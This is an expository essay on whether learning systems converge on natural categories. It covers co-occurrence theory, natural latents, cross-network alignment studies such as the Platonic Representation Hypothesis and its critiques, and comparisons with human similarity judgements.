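Suppose there are only four things to observe: a gull, a wave, a camel and a dune. Gulls and waves tend to turn up together, and so do camels and dunes. An ordered pair of observations has probability 0.1 if it contains the same thing twice or two things that tend to turn up together, and 0.025 otherwise. The probabilities of the four pairs that start with any given thing add up to 0.25, so all four things are equally common. If the two observations in a pair were independent, every ordered pair would have probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

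| Pairs | Probability | Ratio to chance | PMI | PMI + 0.223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a group (gull–gull, gull–wave, camel–dune) | 0.1 | 1.6 | ln 1.6 ≈ 0.470 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Across groups (gull–camel, wave–dune) | 0.025 | 0.4 | ln 0.4 ≈ −0.916 | −ln 2 ≈ −0.693 |

With an offset of 0.223, the learner needs only one number per observation. It can separate the two groups without any labels by placing the gull and the wave at 0.833 and the camel and the dune at −0.833. Multiplying any two of these numbers gives 0.693 within a group and −0.693 across groups, as the table requires.

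The offset of 0.223 is the logarithm of 5/4, so it arises when training uses five positive pairs for every four negative ones. With a larger share of positive pairs, the learner needs a second number for each observation, with the same value for all four. With a smaller share, no representation can match the table exactly, because the inner products of a set of points, added up over all pairs, equal the squared length of the points' sum, which can't be negative. For example, equal numbers of positive and negative pairs give no offset, and the sixteen PMI values then add up to about −3.6. The best the learner can do in that case is similarities of about 0.62 and −0.62, which still separate the groups.

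Huh and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible if the world is smooth enough. Their condition rules out, among other things, any two different observations occurring together more often than chance, as gulls and waves do. The four observations show that the condition isn't necessary for an exact match. But the proof doesn't cover the worlds that matter most here, because a learner can group different things by co-occurrence only if they occur together more often than chance.

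The learner's groups separate the seaside from the desert, but a person asked to sort the four items might well have put the gull with the camel, since both are animals. Co-occurrence in time groups things by kind only to the extent that things of the same kind appear together, and often they don't. Cows, for example, are near grass more often than they are near whales, even though cows and whales are both mammals.

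### Unseen emeralds and vague captions

The derivation does not solve Goodman's riddle. Anything that occurred with green emeralds before t occurred equally often with grue ones, so the PMI is the same under either description. The two descriptions apply to different emeralds only after t, and the training data contain no co-occurrences from then.

A photograph usually carries no date, so a network that receives only pixels can't tell grue from green. This rules out grue itself, but not similar predicates that don't involve time. For example, a network could treat every shade of green in its training data as green and every other shade of green as blue, which would be consistent with the table of co-occurrences.

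The problem arises well before t. The derivation assumes a fixed list of observations, each recurring often enough for the learner to estimate how often it occurs with the others, but photographs hardly ever recur exactly. To estimate how often gulls accompany waves, a network must already treat different photographs of gulls as alike, and the derivation doesn't explain how it learns to. Huh and colleagues would presumably appeal to the bias towards simple solutions. That may be right, but then the bias has to explain why the network learns green rather than grue, and the PMI argument doesn't help explain it.

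The step from images to captions raises a separate problem, because captions leave things out. Suppose the gull and the camel are both captioned "an animal", and the wave and the dune are both captioned "a landscape". The probabilities from the example then add up to 0.25 for "an animal" occurring with "an animal", and 0.25 for "an animal" occurring with "a landscape". Each caption makes up half of the total, so chance also predicts 0.25, and every PMI is zero. A learner with only these captions would find no structure, while one with the photographs would find two clear groups. With the equally brief captions "the seaside" and "the desert", the learner would find the same two groups as it would from the photographs.

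Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They give the examples that language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two representations will agree up to a limit set by the information the two kinds of data share. In a preliminary test, they found that longer captions produced closer agreement between language and vision networks.

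This repair is plausible, but it changes what agreement would show. People who write captions tend to mention what matters to people. If a vision network and a language network agree only on the distinctions that captions preserve, then people helped select those distinctions. The proof also assumes that events are equally frequent in both kinds of data, but people write about sharks far more often than they meet them.

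### Which pairs count as related

In the four-observation world, a pair was positive if the two observations were close in time. Suppose the positive pairs instead come from an illustrated encyclopaedia, where the gull is usually on the same page as the camel and the wave on the same page as the dune. If the probabilities are the same as before, the calculations are too, but the learner will now separate animals from landscapes.

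In *Contextures*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a general theory. They describe a large class of training methods as learning the association between an input and a second variable, which they call the context. The context of a photograph might be its label, its caption or an altered copy of it.

To see what the learner will pick up, give every possible context a number. Then, for each input, work out the average of that number over the contexts that go with the input. This averaging preserves some patterns well and destroys others. The patterns it preserves best are called the top singular functions. Zhai and colleagues prove that, when training succeeds, a representation with d numbers per input contains the top d of these patterns or combinations of them. (They leave out the pattern that gives every input the same number, since it carries no information. Some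 training methods also weight the patterns, for instance in favour of larger classes.)

In the original example, the context of an observation is whatever occurs close to it in time. We can assign 1 to the gull and the wave, and −1 to the camel and the dune. Of the observations near a gull, 80% are gulls or waves and 20% are camels or dunes, so the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average is also 0.6 near a wave, and −0.6 near a camel or a dune, so the pattern keeps 60% of its original strength. If we instead assign 1 to the two animals and −1 to the two landscapes, the average near each of the four is zero, because animals and landscapes are equally common there. Averaging over this context therefore removes the difference between animals and landscapes. With the encyclopaedia as context, the first pattern averages to zero and the second keeps 60% of its strength.

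Zhai and colleagues call this surviving share the compatibility of a task with a context. They prove that, under certain conditions, a representation built from the top patterns has the best worst-case performance of any representation on tasks that are sufficiently compatible with its context, though it may be useless for other tasks.

Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on the same theory, works out the extreme case in which every input has exactly one label. The patterns that mark an input's label survive at full strength, and all others vanish. If people labelled stones as grue or bleen, and went on doing so after t, a network that learned the labels perfectly would therefore represent grue and bleen, and need not keep green and blue.

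The theory offers a different explanation of why large networks agree. As a network grows, it gets closer to the top patterns of its context, so networks that share a context come to share a representation. Zhai and colleagues tested this on a table about abalone, a type of sea snail. Each snail's context was one of the 30 snails most similar to it. They computed the top 128 patterns exactly and compared them with what neural networks had learned. With a well-chosen width and depth, the mutual nearest-neighbour score was above 0.8, whereas the scores Huh and colleagues found between language and vision networks were mostly below 0.2. Making the networks even larger did not help and sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because very large networks are harder to train.

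Zhai and colleagues conclude that what networks converge on is more subjective than the phrase "underlying reality" in Huh and colleagues' hypothesis suggests, because people design the contexts.

This seems right about labels and captions, but it is less convincing for some other contexts. Someone who trains a network on successive frames of a film assumes that things usually persist from one moment to the next, but doesn't supply a list of categories. An animal or a robot could use the same assumption just as well. Cropping a photograph in two ways is an intermediate case, because the designer has to decide which changes leave the subject the same. So whether people designed a context matters less than whether learners with quite different purposes would also have access to it. The theory suggests looking for categories that are natural for the data by computing the top patterns for several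 contexts of this sort and seeing which ones recur. A pattern that appeared with nearness in time, nearness in space and touch would be a much better candidate than one that appeared only with captions.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has looked for a result that doesn't depend on a particular training method. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. He proposes that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that learners built in many different ways end up with nearly the same ones.

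Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a narrower result about two learners, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each learner explains the predictions with a latent variable, a quantity that appears in the model but not among the observations, and the two latent variables may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

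The answer involves two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, when a gas has settled to an even temperature, that temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated portions of the gas. It is redundant because we can estimate it from either portion. It also mediates because, once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives us almost no information about the other.

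The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. The proof is short in the exact case. Let M be a mediating variable and R a redundant one. Because R is redundant, we can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the two results are also independent given M. Independent results can always be equal only if they don't vary, so R has only one possible value once we know M.

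Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners' variables mediate, meaning that each fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is also redundant, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from either one alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

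Their numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority side is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem allows for such errors and guarantees that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most twice as much, about 0.12 bits.

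The majority side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If we know only that heads won, a first batch with 900 heads still leads us to expect about 900 in the second. The coin's bias comes closer. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times to be an approximate natural latent, because the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give roughly the same estimate of it. How good the approximation is depends on how precisely we state the bias. A bias stated to ten decimal places explains everything that the two halves have in common, but nobody could recover it from 500 rolls. We can usually recover a bias rounded to one decimal place, but it leaves some of the connection between the halves unexplained. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

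### What natural latents leave undecided

An online essay on the ideas behind the theory, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the example of several random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. We can estimate the general statistical properties of dogs from any of the sets, and given those properties the sets are roughly independent. The properties are therefore an approximate natural latent, so two learners who have both studied dogs should be able to translate their general knowledge of dogs into each other's terms.

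But this construction starts from a category that someone has already chosen. Suppose we fill each set with random members of the category "dog or teapot" instead. We could again estimate the general properties of the category from any of the sets, and the sets would be roughly independent given those properties. The same is true of grue things. Random sampling from any category produces a natural latent of this kind, so the construction can't explain why "dog" is a better category than "dog or teapot".

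A more promising approach is to take two parts of one animal, such as the head and the hindquarters. We can usually tell a dog from a cat by either part, so the species is close to redundant. It doesn't mediate between the parts, because even among dogs, one with a large head probably has large hindquarters too. But by the main theorem, any variable that does mediate must determine the species, at least approximately. So any learner that has met both dogs and cats, and fully accounts for the correlation between heads and hindquarters, has the information needed to tell the two species apart, whatever its makers wanted and whether or not it has a word for either. The teapot problem doesn't arise here, because nobody sampled the animals by category. Of all the arguments here, this one comes closest to showing that an ordinary category is natural for the data.

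A learner can have the information that defines a category without grouping things by it. An encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but no similarity measure would place two encrypted photographs of dogs together. Critics of the natural abstraction programme have pointed out that its theorems concern how much information variables share, and ignore how a learner stores that information and how much computation it would take to extract it. Bob's variable may determine Alice's only through a calculation that nobody could carry out, so the theorems don't predict high alignment scores. Wentworth and Lorell do suggest that learners with limited internal bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent contains no more than is necessary to connect the observables. That is a reasonable conjecture about real networks, but they don't prove it.

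The assumption that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions is strong. The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but no two separately trained networks make identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a guarantee for equal predictions needn't extend to nearly equal ones. The assumption also excludes Goodman's riddle. Someone who expects the first emerald after t to be blue disagrees with the rest of us about an observation, so if the observables include that emerald, the theorem doesn't apply to that person and us.

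Finally, the two learners must divide the world into the same observables. For example, two particles on a line might always be on the same side of its midpoint. If the observables are the particles' positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But the same system can be described by the particles' centre of mass and the gap between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the gap doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, which gives all learners a strong reason to divide the world into small neighbouring regions. This is persuasive for gases and for the parts of an animal, but less so for the two particles, because physicists use both descriptions and regard neither as a mistake.

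## Comparisons of networks with one another

None of these proofs covers the networks people actually use, so we have to measure whether those networks share a similarity structure. In the best-known attempt, Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks trained with different aims, on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only the shadows of things, which in this analogy are photographs and captions. Other groups have since re-examined the evidence, and it now supports a narrower claim.

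### The evidence of 2024

Signs of agreement between networks date back to at least 2015, when Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the lower layers of one vision network to the upper layers of another with a small trained adapter. The combined network still performed well, even when one of the original networks had learned to name objects and the other to name places. Other researchers later found single units in different vision networks that respond to the same pattern.

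Huh and colleagues found that among their 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then asked whether the trend extends to comparisons between vision networks, which take only images, and language models, which take only text and learn by predicting the next word. They gave the vision networks 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether images that the vision networks placed close together had captions that the language models also placed close together.

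Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision networks also agreed more with language models. Alignment was higher for CLIP, a vision network trained on captions, and fell after CLIP was trained further on ImageNet labels. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of large differences.

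### Agreement that comes from size

Capable networks also tend to be large, and Gröger and colleagues showed that size alone can raise an alignment score.

One cause is width, meaning how many numbers a representation contains. CKA compares two tables of similarities between items, including each item's similarity to itself. When random representations contain many more numbers than there are items, almost any two items are nearly unrelated, so each table has large entries on its diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables resemble each other even if the representations have nothing in common. If both representations consist of independent random numbers, d for each of n items, the CKA score averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 if d is 256 and 0.8 if d is 4,096. The numbers in a real representation are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but Gröger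 and colleagues found that chance agreement grew with width in real vision networks too.

Depth can raise the reported similarity between two networks because of how researchers choose the layers. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. For two networks with 12 layers each, there are 144 comparisons, while for a network with 40 layers and one with 80, there are 3,200. Even if all the scores are due to chance, the highest of 3,200 will tend to exceed the highest of 144.

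To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with another image's caption. Any agreement that remains is accidental. They repeat this a few hundred times, searching for the best layers each time, and find the score s₀ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), or zero if the real score s is below s₀. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

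They applied this null calibration to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Width does not affect the chance level of the nearest-neighbour score, because two random sets of ten neighbours are equally unlikely to overlap however many numbers represent each item.

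A correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a weak trend in overall geometry, but most of the apparent trend came from network size. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which items are near each other. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since items would also have the same neighbours in two networks with the same geometry.

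### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

How much this surviving agreement means depends on what counts as near. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some of them have little to do with the item because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. It compared DINOv2, a self-supervised vision network, with OpenLLaMA, a language model.

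| Items in the collection | Neighbours counted (k) | Share of the collection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.135 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 10 | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.008 |
| 15 million | 1 | 1 in 15 million | 0.001 |

When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score hardly changed.

Their example of the problem is a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both networks may choose the only other car as its nearest neighbour. In a large one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same model of car. The networks then disagree, even though each has found a closer match.

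Koepke and colleagues also compared networks that take the same kind of data, because a stricter test might lower every score. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes gave the same single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, however large the collection, and two versions of DINOv2 did so between 35% and 45% of the time. Scores between networks that take the same kind of data never fell by more than half, while the image–text score fell by a factor of about fifty. Longer captions raised the image–text scores but did not stop the fall, and the pattern was the same with other choices of network. Most of the exact matches that remained in the larger collections were near-duplicates that a filter had missed.

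A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, so the two networks are related even at this scale. But Koepke and colleagues point out that networks with the same representation would agree at every scale, and these two do not.

The coarse scale may be more relevant to a question about categories, because two networks can both group dogs together while disagreeing about which of a million dogs is most like a given dog. But the coarse score is stable, not high. Even among the nearest 1%, the two networks shared only about one neighbour in seven.

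The trend with capability also depends on the size of the collection. When the researchers compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among a million items, better language models no longer agreed with DINOv2 noticeably more than worse ones did. The trend returned when they compared the nearest 1% instead.

The link between alignment and test results has also weakened as language models have improved. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two in the 19 language models from the original study, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 others, most of them newer. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted alignment less accurately than guessing the average of the added models. Alignment had levelled off while test results kept rising. This also happened with models that had only learned to predict text, so later training as chat assistants doesn't explain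 it. On a common-sense test and a measure of text prediction, the line still had some predictive value when alignment was measured with the neighbour score, but not with CKA or RSA.

There are two reasons for caution about the levelling-off. The newest language models tested date from 2025, so the result doesn't cover the strongest systems of 2026. And the vision network was always a version of DINOv2, which may have limited how far alignment could rise.

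### What image and text networks share

To find out what vision networks and language models have in common, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, with captions of different lengths written by Google's Gemini. As a ceiling for comparison, they used the agreement between networks that receive the same kind of data. On RSA, agreement was about 0.95 between two vision networks from the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Among language models that read the same captions, agreement about the order of similarities within a category was 0.94 to 0.98.

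Agreement between image and text networks was 83% to 92% of the vision ceiling on centered kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51% to 58% on representational similarity analysis (RSA). Longer captions raised the scores only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions was not the only obstacle to agreement.

CKA gives most weight to the largest directions of variation, which suggests that the agreement is concentrated in those directions. The researchers tested this by keeping only the largest few directions of each representation. With three directions, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the others. The score hardly fell when they did the same with two vision networks, so the smaller directions contain structure rather than just noise. Vision networks share this structure with one another,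 but language models arrange it differently.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share coarse categories but order the items within them differently. When they averaged all the photographs in each ImageNet category and compared the averages, agreement between images and text was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. But the averaging relied on ImageNet's categories, so it can't show that either network would have drawn the same boundaries on its own.

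However, image–text agreement in the same study reached 77% to 85% of the vision ceiling within single categories, compared with 51% to 58% for all photographs together. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so well over 99% of all pairs of photographs come from different ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about questions such as whether a particular spaniel is more like a particular lorry or teapot. People have no settled opinion on such questions either, and, as with the orange and Bill Gates, it is doubtful whether a shared set of categories requires agreement on them.

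### Relations and distances

The neighbour score and CKA differ both in scale and in how they use distances, so *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adds the missing comparisons, including a global measure that ignores distances. This measure uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, directly or through other items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common, regardless of their length.

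After null calibration, all 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would produce. The overlap rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. The study concludes that networks converge on relations at the global scale as well as the local one.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a score built on a minimum spanning tree was likely to follow the neighbour score closely. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours.

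The study then asks whether the networks also agree about distances. It keeps the same shared links but gives each one a weight. If a link has length a in one network and b in the other, after rescaling, the weight is

exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10% and the average share of the original scores that remained.

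| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 6% | 6% |

Lower scores were inevitable, because a stricter test gives every mismatch less weight. More informatively, scores rose less steeply with capability as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and tree links. Still, the first two rows suggest that when two networks share a neighbour, their distances to it often differ by only about a tenth. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the tolerance. The image–text tests also used only the 1,024 Wikipedia items, so they don't test the point about larger collections.

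### Carrying a word from one network to another

All these studies compare how networks arrange their inputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compared how changes inside networks affect their outputs. For each word, they calculated which change to the numbers in a layer most increases a network's tendency to produce that word. This change is also a list of numbers, so it gives the word a position in a second space. They call this space J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that the calculation uses.

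The first comparison covered 23 language models from five families. The arrangement of 1,456 words in late layers had an average similarity of 0.78 between families, measured with a version of CKA that corrects for chance. Shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002. Much of this agreement comes from the final step, in which a model converts its last layer into words. The word vectors used in that step scored 0.64 on their own.

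Next, they fitted a single rotation between two networks on one set of words and used it to map other words from one network to the other. In one case, they took the change that turns "dog" into "elephant" in a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, a network that answers questions about pictures. In tests with two dog photographs side by side, applying such a change to one half made Qwen3-VL report the new object only in that half 92% of the time.

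Qwen3-VL had trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. The rotated vectors worked in both directions for every pair of a classifier and a language model, but they had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving network's own vectors. About two-thirds of that effect also went to related categories, so a vector for one breed of dog would mostly raise the scores of dogs in general.

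Self-supervised DINO-type vision networks did not match the language models in J-space at all, and did worse than comparison networks whose layers had random weights. Murphy and Brostow infer that J-space alignment requires a network trained all the way through to a meaningful output. DINO networks have no such output, so Murphy and Brostow had to attach one, which may fully explain the poor match.

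But human categories could also explain the contrast. The classifiers had never received text, but they had learned 1,000 categories that people chose and named. The language models had learned how people use the same names, while the DINO networks had learned neither the categories nor how people use their names.

### Where these studies conflict

Most of the conflict is about what "converge" means. Huh and colleagues meant that alignment rises as networks improve, even if it is still far from complete. Koepke and colleagues ask whether the networks are approaching the same representation, which would require agreement at every scale. Scores that rise to 0.16 and hold up only for coarse neighbourhoods can meet the first definition but not the second. The dispute between Gröger and colleagues and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is similar. Both analysed 204 pairs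 of networks on the same Wikipedia items and found that neighbour agreement survives calibration, but they differ over whether to call the surviving agreement local or relational.

Gröger and colleagues found little convergence on CKA after calibration, whereas Koepke and colleagues found image–text CKA scores close to the ceiling, also after calibration. These findings may seem to conflict, but the studies asked different questions and used different captions. Gröger and colleagues tested whether the scores grow with capability, using Wikipedia's original captions. Koepke and colleagues measured how high the scores are when the captions are long. The original captions are so brief that language models from different families agree less about them than about longer ones, with an RSA score of 0.75 compared with at least 0.92, and a vision network could hardly agree with a language model more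 than language models agree with each other.

The studies leave open whether the neighbour score keeps rising as language models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues found that it rises steadily with capability among three older families of language model, while Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off among newer ones. Both findings could be right for the networks tested. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare language models with vision networks that have improved as much, which none of these studies has done.

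### Whether shared structure represents reality

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even perfect alignment would leave open what the networks represent. It draws on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and the person made no mistake about the horse. We would ordinarily want to say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for one. Two networks that both confuse horses with dogs in poor light could have identical similarity structures, and their alignment score would be the same whether they represented dogs or dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. The difficulty resembles Goodman's, because the evidence fits the ordinary category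 and the contrived one equally well.

Landau and Keren also see Gröger and colleagues' result as a practical example of the problem. This seems mistaken, because null calibration removes the agreement that unrelated representations would show by chance and has no bearing on what the remaining agreement is about.

Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can reply by defending a weaker version of it. In their mathematical argument, Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only an index that links observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, networks converge on the statistics of which observations occur together, and the hypothesis doesn't require a theory of what a state represents. Landau and Keren accept that this weaker version leaves the nature of reality open, but they object that Huh and colleagues also liken their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that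 science is converging on the truth. The objection is fair, but the weaker version is enough for the question of natural categories, because a category could be natural for the data whatever its metaphysical status.

A more ambitious reply would use evidence about function. Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it and on that use's history of success and failure. Murphy and Brostow offer some evidence of this kind. After they added a rotated vector for a new object to an image, Qwen3-VL's answers to questions about visual attributes matched the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the vector. So the rest of the network used the altered state much as it would use a picture of that object.

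But success and failure require a standard, which for an image classifier is the label a person gave the photograph. If the classifier classifies a poorly lit horse as a dog, that is an error because someone labelled the picture "horse". A functional theory would therefore settle what the classifier represents partly by appeal to human categories.

### Networks with common origins

Agreement among many networks is weaker evidence than it would be if the networks had been developed independently. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Koepke and colleagues say this overlap would lead us to expect broad agreement at the level of categories. Developers also copy successful designs from one another. Huh and colleagues add that a design may succeed partly because it suits the available computer chips, which pushes developers towards the same few methods.

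The test items also come from people, since Wikipedia's editors chose the pictures and wrote the captions. In the larger Wikipedia collection that Koepke and colleagues used, the most frequent captions were "coat of arms" and "Town hall". If a vision network groups the coats of arms together and a language model groups their captions together, their groupings match on a category that exists because people designed its members to look alike.

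Shuffling the captions does not correct for this, because agreement that comes from shared training is not accidental. Common origins also affect the ceilings. The two OpenLLaMA models belong to one family, and DINOv3 is a later version of DINOv2, so the high agreement within each pair may come partly from a shared recipe. If so, the ceilings are too high as estimates of how much any two good vision networks would agree, and they make the gap between images and text look larger than it is. DINOv2 and CLIP, which share no training recipe, did agree less than pairs from the same family, but their agreement held up far better in large collections than agreement between images and text.

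Testing more networks of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not remove the problem. Suppose photographers nearly always put an animal in the middle of the picture, and captions nearly always name it. Any number of networks trained on such pictures and captions might all separate animals from their surroundings. Their agreement would not show whether a learner would do the same with pictures from a camera that nobody had aimed.

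## Comparisons of networks with human similarity judgements

Networks could agree with one another and still group things differently from people. Testing this requires a large number of human judgements and a way to give a network the same task. Many recent studies take both from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that the psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues assembled.

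### The THINGS task

The odd-one-out data for THINGS have grown to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, according to Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. The objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so these choices cover less than half of one per cent of them. To fill the gaps, researchers fit a model that gives each object a position, computes a similarity s for each pair, and turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

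P(i and j belong together) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))]

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Even a perfect model of these people could predict only about 67% of their choices on such a triplet. The noise ceiling for THINGS as a whole happens to be 67% too.

If the objects fell into 27 equally large categories, such as animals, food and furniture, about 89% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories. The real categories vary in size, so the true share differs, but a typical triplet probably still spans three. The odd-one-out score therefore depends heavily on how people and networks relate different categories, and less on whether they draw the same boundaries. Hebart's team also included only objects with a concrete English name, so every item belongs to a category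 that is natural for people.

To test a vision network, researchers feed in each photograph separately, without instructions, and infer the network's choice from its representations in one of the last layers. They can test a language model more as they would a person, by asking it questions. Studdiford and colleagues asked each model which of two named objects was more like a third. With this method, a low score can mean that the model's similarity structure is different from people's, or only that the model is bad at answering questions.

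### Training mattered more than accuracy

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found only a very weak link between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their agreement with people's odd-one-out judgements. ImageNet accuracy did predict success well on a second set of triplets, which the researchers built from the broad groups in CIFAR-100, another collection of labelled photographs. The task there was to find which two pictures shared a broad label, whereas people had judged more freely in the first set. The weak link therefore did not arise because good classifiers are bad at odd-one-out tasks in general.

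Muttenthaler and colleagues then examined the effects of training task and architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) separately. Networks with the same architecture but different training tasks differed substantially in their agreement with people. When the training task was the same, networks with different architectures agreed with people about equally well, although their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. The results were similar on two other datasets, for which 20 people each had arranged 118 or 144 images on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

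The training task mattered even without human labels. Two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, agreed with people more than did three self-supervised networks that learned only from matching pairs, without negative pairs to push apart, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet. These results suggest that the designer's choice of task contributes a good deal to human-like similarity structure, since any good way of learning from photographs should have found that structure if the photographs alone determined it.

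The networks that agreed best with people had learned from captions or from a labelled collection much larger than ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear adjustment to some of the human choices and tested it on held-out objects. With the adjustment, the best networks matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices, or about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. A model fitted directly to the human choices matched about 64%. The caption-trained networks scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data of the same kind would close the gap. Other researchers have since retrained whole networks on such human choices.

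Agreement also varied with the kind of object. The researchers kept only triplets that their model of human choices predicted correctly, so that a network could in principle score 100%. They then sorted the triplets by the property that best explained why people had paired two of the objects. The networks represented animals and food well but did poorly on sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet, possibly because objects such as a crown and a throne look nothing alike and are related through the monarchy. Networks trained on captions or on the largest labelled dataset did much better on sports equipment. But language supervision did not help with every kind of object, since the caption-trained networks were among the worst on vehicles before the linear adjustment.

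### How newer models score

Studdiford and colleagues gave 77 open-weight language models a version of the task, using the names of 128 THINGS objects. They collected 35,000 answers from each model and used them to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space. They rotated, shifted and rescaled that space to fit the human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human positions it explained.

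Larger language models agreed better with people, unlike the vision networks of 2022. But once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models, overall size no longer predicted agreement. The best predictor was instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This may have made the models' similarity structure more human, as Studdiford and colleagues believe. It may also have made the models better at answering the question, since a model without this training may continue the prompt in some irrelevant way, which would look like disagreement with people.

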